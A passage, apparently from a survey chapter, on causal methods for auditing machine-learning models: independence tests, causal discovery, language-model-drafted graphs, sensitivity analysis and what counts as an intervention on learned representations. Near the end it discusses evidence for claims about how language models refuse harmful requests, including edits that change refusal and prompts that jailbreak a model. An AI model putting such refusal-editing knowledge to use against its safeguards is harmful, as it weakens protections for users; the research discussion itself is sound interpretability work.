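The interpretation of this failure depends on why old patients are more severely ill. If age itself makes the disease worse, the model isn't counterfactually invariant to age, but its dependence runs through severity, which an auditor of a diagnostic tool would probably accept. If age and severity only share a common cause, for example because the old patients in the data live further from a doctor and come in later, the model fails the test even though it is invariant to age. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs exclude a common cause of X⊥ and Z, and that where one exists, their penalties discard more information than necessary.

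The same problem may affect *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies the plain penalty to reward models for language models. It sorts answers into bins by length and penalises differences between the bins' reward distributions. If difficult questions get longer and more careful answers, even a reward model that ignores length will give different rewards to answers in different bins.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, object to forcing a model to pass. In the example, a developer would have to give young patients higher scores than equally ill old ones, or otherwise treat similar patients differently. Passing can also make scores inaccurate, even when the label is fine. The lesion-only model passes because it gives an image with a lesion a score of 0.80 in both hospital populations. But 97%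 of patients with a lesion are ill in population 1 and only 31% in population 0, so the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Petersen and colleagues point out that, except in special cases, no risk score can satisfy this independence and also be accurate within each group.

Any label that divides a continuous quantity into classes can cause a false alarm. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for normally distributed variables: if two variables are independent given a third and all three are related, the first two are no longer independent given a version of the third that is cut into classes. Suppose a score and a confounder each have a correlation of 0.8 with severity and no other connection. Their correlation is zero among patients with exactly the same severity, but about 0.39 among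 all patients above the median severity. More data would make this false alarm more statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues recover the correlations between the underlying variables by assuming that the variables were normally distributed before they were divided into classes. The first version of their test reduces every class label to "high" or "low", which wastes information. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that avoids this step and needs less data.

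Selection can also cause false alarms. Among ill patients in the archive that kept only images with a marker or a lesion, the lesion-only model gives unmarked images 0.80 and marked ones an average of 0.68, as if it treated the marker as evidence of health. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that under selection bias, independence tests may be invalid unless the auditor states assumptions about how the selection worked. Comparisons of a model's performance across groups have the same limitation.

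### No test works without assumptions

Holding severity itself fixed would remedy the coarse label, but if severity is a continuous measurement, the limit already mentioned applies. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that a test that keeps false positives to 5% for every continuous distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, however large the sample.

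The reason is that any true dependence can be mimicked by hiding information in far-off decimal places, as in the earlier example. Suppose a model's score varies with age among equally ill patients. Now imagine a second world in which the last digits of the severity measurement encode each patient's score. Severity then determines the score exactly, so the score can't vary with age or anything else among patients with the same severity. For any given test, some encoding of this kind makes the data from the two worlds look practically the same. A test that rarely finds a dependence in the second world, where none exists, must therefore rarely find the real one in the first.

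Auditors don't expect severity scores to contain coded messages, but the theorem still matters because it means that every useful test assumes something about how the other variables change with the one held fixed, usually that they change smoothly. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption easier to judge. The test regresses each of the two variables on the third and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of cases. It is enough for each to shrink faster than 1/√n, which many standard regression methods achieve on reasonably smooth relationships.

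He and colleagues find that, for the kernel-based tests they study, the difficulty comes entirely from estimating the averages at each value of the third variable. An auditor who knew the true averages could construct a test that is both valid and able to detect dependence. They also found that adjusting a test to detect more can increase false positives. With 200 cases for fitting the regressions, some settings produced many false positives, and choosing the setting that seemed most powerful tended to select these, because regression errors were counted as signal. With 1,000 cases, the false-positive rate stayed under control. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, reduce such errors by splitting the data, using auxiliary data and, where possible, fitting simpler functions.

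A yes-or-no diagnosis avoids these difficulties but may hide differences in severity. An exact severity score removes the false alarm, but the test then depends on a good regression.

### When invariance of distributions is enough

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, offer a reply to the coin example: robustness may not require invariance for individuals. Let R(v, y) be a model's average loss on cases with confounder or attribute value v and label y. Its total loss in some population is

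Σ_y P(y) Σ_v P(v | y) R(v, y)

If the output is independent of V given Y, then R(v, y) is the same for every v, and P(v | y) drops out of the sum. The loss therefore can't change when the association between V and Y changes, as long as the label frequency and the mechanism producing the images stay the same. This result doesn't depend on defining the male version of a woman's X-ray, which Petersen and colleagues regard as very hard to do because sex affects body shape, tissue, organ size and the way a disease appears.

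Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies. They selected training data in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then varied this figure from 10% to 95% in six test sets. An ordinary network was the most accurate on data like its training data but got worse quickly as the association weakened or reversed. A network penalised for plain dependence on sex relied on sex in the opposite direction. Networks with a smaller gap between the sexes among patients with the same diagnosis tended to have a more stable loss.

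Makar and D'Amour got the most stable network by penalising plain dependence instead of that gap, after weighting the cases so that sex and pneumonia became unrelated. Training used batches of 64 images, which on average would contain only about two men with pneumonia, too few to estimate the gap. They assume that pneumonia looks much the same in both sexes. They note that this kind of assumption would fail for heart conditions in children and adults, which look very different on an electrocardiogram.

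By this standard, the coin model is harmless but useless. If technicians started placing markers on the right for ill patients, the random mirroring would still hide their choice, and the model would still be right half the time. But if the archive stopped mirroring images, U would always be 0 and the output would be the side the technician chose, so the model's accuracy would depend entirely on how technicians place markers.

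The evidence an auditor needs depends on what may change. If the concern is that disease rates will shift between known hospitals, an independence test given the diagnosis is enough, provided that the diagnosis is fine-grained and each hospital keeps producing the same kinds of images. The auditor can check the second condition with later records, because the distribution of scores within each combination of hospital and diagnosis should stay the same. If a hospital will use a new scanner or new software, the auditor needs images made with it, ideally of patients whom the old equipment has also imaged. To show that no individual's result depends on Z, the auditor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in Z, with U held fixed. For the coin model, moving the markers in a few hundred stored images would be enough to show that its results depend on them.

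After a failed test, the auditor should first measure what the label leaves out. If the age gap disappears among patients with equal severity, the model probably isn't using age in any other way, and the auditor then has to decide whether to accept the path through severity. For a printed marker, the auditor can instead edit the images to find out whether the model uses it. Nobody can edit a patient's age, so for age the auditor has to rely on records and a defensible graph.

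## Where the graph comes from and what a wrong graph does

The hospital graph was invented for the example, but a real auditor has three main ways to get one. People who know how the data arose can declare the graph, an algorithm can search for it in the data, or a language model can draft it from the variable names. CAFÉ relied on a declared graph. LIBERTy's graphs were certain to be right only because the researchers had written the equations behind the texts. Most auditors can't be that sure, and a single wrong arrow can reverse an audit's conclusion.

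### What one wrong arrow does

Suppose the auditor mistakes the printed marker for the outline of a catheter, which can cause infections. The auditor then draws H → M → Y → L, which makes the marker a mediator between population and disease. This graph has no back-door path from M to Y, so the auditor takes the observed difference of 0.72 as the marker's effect on the disease. The 0.57 change in the score of the model f then seems to be a reasonable response to a real cause, although under the correct graph all of it is bias.

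The missing arrow from H to Y causes the wrong estimate here. If the auditor had included it, the back-door formula would have required adjusting for H, and the marker's estimated effect would have been zero, even with the mistaken arrow from M to Y still in the graph.

Adjusting for a collider can make a sound model look biased. Suppose two fair coins are tossed many times, and a model's score is 1 if the first coin is heads and 0 if it is tails. The model ignores the second coin. A third variable records whether at least one coin was heads. Both coins affect this variable, but an auditor who drew the arrows backwards would take it for a common cause and hold it fixed. Among the cases with at least one heads, the average score is 0.5 when the second coin is heads and 1 when it is tails, because the first coin must then be heads. The auditor would conclude that heads on the second coin lowers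 the score by 0.5. The full data contain a warning, because the two coins are independent and a common cause would normally have made them associated. This warning disappears if the dataset includes only cases with at least one heads.

Fairness verdicts are just as sensitive to the graph. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives an example of two graphs that generate the same joint distribution but lead to different fairness judgments. The same can happen in the hiring example. In the original graph, the region where applicants grew up affected their religious observance. Suppose instead that observant families chose the region for its congregations, so the arrow runs from observance to region. The data could be identical, but the 0.132 that counted as spurious would now be an effect of observance. The model −0.2A + 0.4E + 0.1R, which satisfied counterfactual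 fairness under the original graph, would violate it by 0.132.

### What data alone can settle

In hospital records, marker and disease are associated, but the association vanishes within each population. The fork M ← H → Y and the chains M → H → Y and Y → H → M all imply exactly this pattern. If H stands for the hospital that treats the patient, the chain that starts with Y is quite plausible, since doctors may refer ill people to a particular hospital. Setting the marker would change the disease rate by 0.72 in the chain M → H → Y and not at all in the other two graphs.

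Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no independence test can distinguish them, however many records there are. The collider M → H ← Y belongs to a different class. It implies that marker and disease are independent until we hold H fixed, which the records contradict. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose causes are not directly connected to each other.

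*Causal discovery* algorithms use such patterns to narrow down the possible graphs. The classic PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It then identifies the colliders and adds any further arrows they imply. Lines that could point either way stay undirected.

*An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2023) lists four common assumptions of such methods: the graph has no cycles, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, the data are faithful to the graph, and no two variables have a common cause outside the graph. Faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations, justifies deleting lines. The absence of hidden common causes justifies reading the remaining lines as direct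 effects, but an audit for confounding is often meant to find out whether such causes exist.

Mistakes can also spread. Zhang and colleagues explain that one reversed arrow may form a cycle with correct arrows, which the algorithm may then reverse to remove the cycle. Perhaps for this reason, learned graphs often differ more than an auditor would like. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) reports six learned graphs of how fairness-improving methods affect models, one for each combination of three datasets and two sensitive attributes. The pairs it compares overlap by only 30–50%. The paper gives this as a reason to learn a new graph for each setting, but errors in discovery could produce the same disagreement.

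### A graph with the model's output in it

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply causal discovery to a trained model by including its predictions among the variables. They train an image classifier as usual and record its predictions Ŷ. For the same images, they collect labels for features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They then run FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows hidden common causes, on the features and predictions. The only background knowledge they impose is that Ŷ causes none of the features.

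FCI returns a graph whose edge marks show how much the data could settle:

| Edge between feature Z and prediction Ŷ | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, possibly through other features |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the prediction, but the two have a hidden common cause |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| none | Z and Ŷ are independent given some set of the measured features |

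A classifier's only input is the image, so the "hidden common cause" must act through some property of the image that nobody has labelled. A double-headed arrow therefore indicates to the auditor that an explanation may be confounded and that the list of features is incomplete.

Sani and colleagues first tested this on 5,000 simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A network trained on the pixels predicted the label correctly 81% of the time. They then left circles out of the list of features, as a real auditor might. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction.

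The horizontal bars make this possible because they make rectangles more likely. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be associated with it even after the auditor held vertical bars fixed. They are not, so rectangles do not cause the prediction. The prediction can't have caused the rectangles either, which leaves a hidden common cause of both.

The experiments on real images are harder to judge. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, the researchers reduced 312 labelled attributes to 26 and repeated the search on 50 resampled datasets. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable possible causes. For a network that detected pneumonia with 75% accuracy, the search was repeated 100 times and picked out three of seven findings: collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs. These make clinical sense, but the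 dataset had only 239 images, and the healthy images were those whose reports listed no findings. Any image with a finding was therefore a pneumonia case, so the findings would be associated with the network's predictions even if it relied on some other difference between the two groups.

Sani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true graph for these networks and suggest checking the results by editing images. Their method needs only the model's predictions, which helps with proprietary systems. But if the data can't rule out hidden common causes, every edge may end up with a circle, and the auditor learns only that the chosen features are not enough to identify the causes. Features that determine the output exactly are also a problem. In the hospital example, fixing the score of f also fixes both marker and lesion, so the two look independent given the score. This violates faithfulness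 because the graph implies no such independence.

### Drawing arrows from experiments

An auditor can run experiments on a text-to-image model instead of inferring a graph's arrows from records. In *BiasConnect*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) examined how correcting one bias affects another. In a preliminary study, they corrected eight kinds of bias one at a time in images of 26 occupations. In over 29.4% of cases, the correction made another bias worse.

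BiasGraph, which Shukla (2025) describes in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, predicts such side effects. To find out how gender affects age in pictures of musicians, the auditor generates 48 images for "a photo of a male musician", 48 for "a photo of a female musician" and 48 for the prompt without a gender. A second model answers questions about each image, such as whether the person is young, middle-aged or old. If the ages differ between the male and female images at a strict significance level (p < 0.0001), the auditor draws an arrow from gender to age. Its weight is

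IS = W(ages under the original prompt) − W(ages with both genders equally represented)

where W is the distance from an ideal distribution, here one with equal shares of each age group. A negative weight means that balancing gender would make the age bias worse. For athletes drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5, the weight from ethnicity to gender was −0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men.

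Shukla compared the predicted weights with what happened after an actual correction. With a correction method called ITI-GEN, the overall correlation was 0.70, ranging from 0.40 for pharmacists to almost 1.00 for nurses, whose graph had only five arrows. The correlation averaged 0.95 when the correction was a change to the prompt, but the prediction itself relies on nearly the same operation. The weights also depend on the model that labels the images. Randomly changing 5% of its labels altered the weights by 10%.

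The arrows in BiasGraph come from interventions, so a hidden common cause can't explain them. But the interventions are on the words of the prompt, and they show only total effects. Gender might affect age through clothing, for example, and Shukla notes that the method can't trace such indirect effects. Each arrow also comes from a separate experiment, so two biases may have arrows in both directions, which a causal graph in the usual sense doesn't allow. The result is best read as a table of how changing one bias affects each of the others.

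### A trained model that predicts graphs

Discovery methods can sometimes single out one graph by assuming more about the equations, for example that all effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. FoundCause (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), a network with about 139 million parameters, learns such clues from simulated datasets whose causal graphs are known. Given a new table of data, it returns a probability for every possible arrow and a separate probability that each pair of variables has a hidden common cause.

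FoundCause averaged an F1 score of 0.531 for arrows on 14 real and partly simulated benchmarks, just ahead of the best older method, at 0.516. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect graph scores 1. FoundCause had the best F1 on only three of the 14 datasets. It did better at identifying which of two variables causes the other, with 78 of 102 real pairs correct.

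Its ability to find hidden confounders matters more for an audit. Blöbaum and colleagues tested this by hiding some variables and asking which pairs of the remaining variables had a hidden common cause. CDFM in the table is another pretrained model, and the figures are again F1 scores.

| Data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to FoundCause's training data | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
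| Five benchmark networks, some well-connected variables hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| All 14 benchmarks, a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

These scores are very low. Some of the pairs are unfair to FCI and CDFM, which give priority to a direct arrow when one variable also causes the other. Without such pairs, FoundCause still scores only 0.158 in the last row. Retraining FoundCause without the part that predicts hidden confounders raised its average F1 for arrows from 0.531 to 0.571, though the researchers trained each version only once. An auditor could use FoundCause to suggest arrows worth investigating, but if it reports no hidden confounder, that is hardly evidence that there is none.

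### Graphs drafted by language models

Language models can contribute knowledge that isn't in the data. Zhang and colleagues started from a graph learned by the PC algorithm and asked GPT-4 about each edge in ten ways, covering both directions and every combination of higher and lower values. GPT-4 rated the effect of poor health on life expectancy at 4 out of 4 and the reverse effect at 2. It rated the effect of a poor food environment on violent crime at 2, and suggested socioeconomic status, urban setting and public policy as confounders. These suggestions may be the most useful part, because an algorithm that uses only the recorded variables can't name a missing one.

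The drafts' accuracy depends on what the language model is given. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 scored an F1 above 85 out of 100 when extracting graphs from clean written descriptions, while smaller models did much worse when the descriptions were noisy. Working from variable names alone is a different task. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on single pairs of variables, notes that judging pairs separately can produce cycles. It also notes that the published graphs used for scoring reflect experts' choices about which steps to include, so an arrow marked as wrong may still be causally valid.

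Language models may also have seen the published graphs during training. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that gpt-5-nano could list the arrows of Asia, a small medical network often used as a benchmark, almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of the other networks. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models recalled the variable names of Sachs, a benchmark from cell biology, far more often than those of five other benchmarks, and therefore excluded Sachs from its main conclusions. But *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's draft with statistical tests, looked for signs that its performance came from memorised graphs and found none.

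For an audit, missing local facts are a bigger obstacle than memorisation. A language model may well list differences between hospitals in scanners and patients. A technician would know that their own hospital prints a marker on its images, but the model would not have that information unless somebody provided it.

### Testing a graph

An auditor can test the independences that a graph implies, no matter who supplied it. The mistaken catheter graph, H → M → Y → L, implies that among patients with a marker, the disease is equally common in both populations. The records show rates of 90% and 10%, so the auditor can reject the graph, provided that someone recorded each patient's population.

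With many variables, even a correct graph will fail some of its tests, because the tests produce false positives. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, ask how many failures are too many. Their answer is to compare the graph with random relabellings of itself:

1. For each variable, list the independences from its non-descendants given its parents, and count how many of these the data reject.
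2. Shuffle the variable names among the positions in the graph many times, and count the rejections for each shuffled version.
3. Find the share of shuffled graphs that have no more rejections than the original. If it is above 5%, the original fits no better than a random graph would, and the test falsifies it.

This only works if the graph's independences are distinctive, so the auditor must also check that no more than 5% of the shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the original. The hospital graph fails this check because two of the 24 possible arrangements of its four variables, or 8%, are equivalent (the original and M ← H ← Y → L). The graph is too small for the procedure, but an auditor can still test its independences one by one.

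In simulations and in data from biology and cloud computing, the true graph passed the test, and the wrong graphs a hypothetical user might draw usually failed. Eulig and colleagues describe "better than random" as a surprisingly demanding standard that both experts and discovery algorithms often fail to meet. But passing is still only weak evidence for a graph, because one with several wrong arrows may pass easily, and Markov-equivalent graphs always imply the same independences.

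Unusual events can provide evidence that ordinary records don't. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, start from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They score an observation x by how rare it is:

S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x)

Suppose a graph contains X → Y and no other cause of Y. During an incident, X takes a 1-in-10 value and Y takes a 1-in-10,000 value. If the mechanism behind Y was working normally, the chance of Y being this extreme given X is typically at most exp(−(S(y) − S(x))), where S is the log of a value's rarity (log 10 for X and log 10,000 for Y). That bound is 1 in 1,000, so the incident is strong evidence against the graph. This test can reject graphs that independence tests can't, because an outlier acts like an intervention on the variable where it began.

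Orchard and colleagues test the hypothesis that a graph is the true one using only a single outlier. They present their tests as the first to do this while controlling false positives and being able to detect a broad class of wrong graphs. The auditor must know where the incident began, or at least how many variables it could have begun in. The tests also require continuous measurements, and the simple version above works only for graphs in which at most one path connects any two variables. An X-ray archive could meet these conditions if a scanner fault suddenly changed the brightness of its images, but a marker that is either present or absent could not provide such an outlier.

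### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No test of this kind can show that every common cause is in the graph. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an auditor has records of the marker and the disease but not of the hospital, and sees a difference of 0.72. If the marker has no effect and one hidden yes-or-no variable U accounts for the whole difference, then

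0.72 = [P(U=1 | M=1) − P(U=1 | M=0)] × [P(Y=1 | U=1) − P(Y=1 | U=0)]

Neither bracket can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.72. The hidden variable U would have to be far more common among patients with a marker, and the disease far more common among patients with U. An auditor who can't think of a variable that strong may conclude that the marker really affects the disease. That conclusion would be wrong here, because the hospital's brackets are 0.9 and 0.8. The calculation shows how strong a hidden variable must be, but someone still has to know whether such a variable exists.

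Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same reasoning to a language model's performance on new data. Developers often estimate this by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. The estimate can be wrong if old and new texts differ in something the model's representation doesn't contain, such as who wrote them. The worst case is

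adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and ν, which grows with the size of the weights. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much of the remaining variation in the loss they explain, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely these two influences are related. Nobody can measure these three directly, but an auditor can roughly estimate plausible values by leaving out known features and seeing how the results change.

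Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems, comparing a well-known collection with altered versions of the same problems. The ordinary adjustment was too optimistic about the altered problems. Omitted variables had to be much stronger to explain the results when the alterations changed the reasoning required than when they were superficial. They also trained smaller models to do well in the worst case. As the assumed strength of hidden confounding (ρ × C_Y × C_D) increased, performance on new data first improved and then declined. Performance peaked at a strength of about 0.8 for rating emotion in sentences but at only 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Assuming too much hidden confounding can therefore also hurt a model.

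Recorded confounders can help an auditor judge how strong an unrecorded one could plausibly be. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the total confounding of a treatment effect among the measured covariates. For each set of covariates S, it calculates the bias that remains after adjusting only for S. This bias is the difference in average outcome between the treated and the untreated within groups defined by S, minus the true effect in those groups. A covariate's credit is the average reduction in bias when it joins the set. In the hospital example, with the marker as the "treatment", the bias is 0.72 with no covariates and zero after adjusting for the hospital, so the hospital gets the full 0.72. A duplicate covariate, such as the serial number of each hospital's only scanner, would halve this credit, as with other Shapley values.

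In simulated data with 17 covariates, the method ranked the five true confounders as the top five across repeated runs. In data from a randomised HIV trial, it correctly found almost no confounding, and when the researchers added confounders artificially, it identified them. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, an illness severity score was among the strongest confounders, and the patient's ID number, included as a check, was credited with almost none of the confounding.

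Brockschmidt and colleagues assume that the measured covariates include every confounder, so their method can't reveal a hidden one. A covariate can also get no credit because it increases the bias in some sets and reduces it in others. But the results give a sensitivity analysis a concrete benchmark. If a hidden variable would have to confound the catheter study more than severity of illness does, doctors can at least discuss whether they know of such a variable.

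## What counts as an intervention on a representation

A causal graph predicts what will happen under do(X = x), but researchers have to decide which real action this expression stands for. The choice is easy for a printed marker, because everyone agrees that erasing it from the image sets M to 0. It is much harder for a variable that a network has learned, such as a direction in its activations that seems to track how ill a patient is. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that it is unclear whether a causal model makes any testable predictions until researchers state which actions count as which interventions.

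### A dialogue about two variables

In one example, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which have mean zero, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause but doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia is certain that A causes B and proposes that Omar test this by setting B to 5. If she is right, A should keep its old distribution, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

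An intervention that sets only B to 5 makes B always equal 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. If B still varies around zero after a change, the change hasn't set B to 5. If B is always 5 but A is now always 1, the change has intervened on A as well.

Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B only when the result matches her prediction. This is a problem because someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. Under that graph, setting B to 5 should move A's average to 2.5. When Omar reports that A still averages zero, that person can answer that Omar must have interfered with A.

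Jørgensen and colleagues formalize Sofia's habit as a rule. They call any rule for which actions count as which interventions an *interpretation*. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution the model predicts for it. Under Sofia's rule, an action counts as an intervention if it sets the chosen variables as specified, leaves every other variable's dependence on its parents unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. These conditions define do() inside the model, but an action meets all three exactly when it produces the predicted distribution. Under this rule, every model that fits the observed data is therefore valid, and no experiment can refute it.

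Suppose an auditor believes that the printed marker causes the disease. The auditor's causal model predicts that erasing every marker will lower the disease rate to 0.14, but the rate stays at 0.5. Under Sofia's rule, the auditor can insist that erasing the markers must also have made people ill. We can reject that excuse because we know independently what erasing a marker does, but we often lack such knowledge about changing a learned variable.

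### Four requirements that lead back to the circle

A better interpretation should be easy to find, one might think. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all seem reasonable:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that some intervention in the model would produce, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
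3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies the graph excludes doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the data. Suppose such an interpretation counts an action as the intervention d. By requirement 4, the action's result fits the graph, so some intervention e reproduces it exactly, perhaps by changing every variable at once. The action still counts as d (requirement 3) and also counts as e (requirement 1), so d and e must predict the same result (requirement 2). Since e predicts what actually happened, d does too, so the model can't be wrong.

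A fifth requirement is that the action sets the chosen variables as specified. This seems so basic that Jørgensen and colleagues never drop it, so resolving the conflict between the requirements means dropping one or more of the others.

| What counts as an intervention | Requirement dropped | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from all its parents | 1 | An action that is perfect on some variables and partial on others |
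| An action that changes several variables counts as an intervention on each one alone | 2 | An action that behaves like an intervention on several variables |
| Sofia's rule where it gives an answer, and otherwise the first suitable intervention in a fixed order | 3 | Some actions that Sofia's rule would have excused |
| Sofia's rule, but new dependencies are allowed | 4 | An action that creates such dependencies, unless the graph connects every pair of variables |
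| Only the simplest action that would do the job | 1 and 2 | A wrong prediction about the simplest action |

The first two readings can be too strict. Under the first, a sensible model can fail if even one available action cuts one variable off from its parents and only partly changes another. Under the second, a model can fail if one action changes two variables together. It is hard to be sure that no such action exists.

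In a simplified example, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. A model with only total cholesterol fits the observed data with an effect of 0.5 per unit. But adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2 rather than 0.5, which refutes the model under either of the first two readings. Under the second reading, reversing the arrow also fails, so no causal graph of total cholesterol and the score is valid. Learned variables may often be mixtures like total cholesterol, in which case the effect of raising one has no single value.

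The last reading in the table is based on common sense. A researcher studying what a week of smoking does to the heart would not want participants who also took up exercise to compensate, because smoking alone is the simpler change. But simplicity depends on how one measures it. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who picks one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. The middle left position carries a penalty and the other two on the left carry a reward, so a model in which side causes reward predicts that going left brings a reward two-thirds of the time. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always lands on the penalty.

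### Exact edits with uncertain meanings

Neural networks seem to avoid these problems. When an auditor patches an activation, anyone with the same weights and input can repeat the edit and get the same output, apart from rounding. Anyone can also check the code to see what the edit changed, so nobody has to argue about whether it disturbed something else.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept this defence as an exception for individual neurons. The network was built as a causal model and its wiring is known, so there is prior reason to prefer one graph over the alternatives, and even Sofia's rule is harmless in this case.

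The defence establishes what happens when a given activation takes a given value, but not which activation represents the marker. Suppose a network represents each X-ray by the sum M + L and the difference M − L, which carry the same information as M and L. For an image with a marker and no lesion, the two numbers are (1, 1). An auditor who takes the first number for the marker and sets it to 0 gets (0, 1), which corresponds to half a marker and *minus* half a lesion, a combination that no X-ray shows. Erasing the marker from the image would have changed both numbers to 0. The two edits are equally exact and repeatable, but only setting both numbers to 0 is an intervention on the marker.

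In this case the auditor can find the right edit by erasing markers from images and observing how the representation changes, which provides the independent check that Sofia lacked. This check isn't available for concepts that nobody knows how to change in the input, or that belong to the model's own behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers could do by training on human feedback, by training on written principles or in some other way. There is no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention. A causal theory of honesty in language models would have to specify which of a model's other traits may change when its honesty does.

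### Evidence for three kinds of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on evidence in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using Pearl's three layers of association, intervention and counterfactuals to sort claims about how a language model refuses harmful requests.

| Layer | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
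| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit works against new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, a certain edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have worked in that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

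Researchers often make stronger claims than evidence in the middle row supports. If patching some components brings refusal about, those components are sufficient for it, but others may be too. Showing that they are *necessary* requires disabling them and finding that refusal disappears. Steering raises a similar problem. Adding a vector to the activations may make a model refuse more often, but the vector may mix several concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

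Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for activations, because researchers can rerun a deterministic model on the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the counterfactual outcome directly. The pessimism is more justified for concepts, because researchers can't test whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful unless they know which edit amounts to recognising harm.

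### When data identify a concept

*Causal representation learning* is the study of when data are enough to recover the variables that produced them. Researchers usually assume that underlying concepts c produce the observed data x through an unknown function g, and try to recover c from x. In general, this is impossible without further assumptions. For example, an autoencoder that stores M + L and M − L can rebuild the data exactly as well as one that stores M and L, so we can't tell from a low reconstruction error which pair is correct.

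Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models, are trained to favor features that are rarely active. This narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions may still do about equally well. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers' descriptions of these features don't show which solution to choose either, because their automated scores can be high even on random structure.

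Concepts are easier to separate when they do not always change together in the data. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Similarly, an auditor who wants to separate a hospital's marker from the grain of its scanner needs images in which one changes without the other.

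How much an auditor needs to recover depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier needs only a representation that preserves linear separability, and that steering needs a block of dimensions containing the concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements.

Identification alone doesn't guarantee correct predictions about new actions. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model can be identified from experiments that each change one variable, yet predict incorrectly when a later action changes two. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about every action they want predictions for, including those they have never tried.

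### Patching a direction the model does not use

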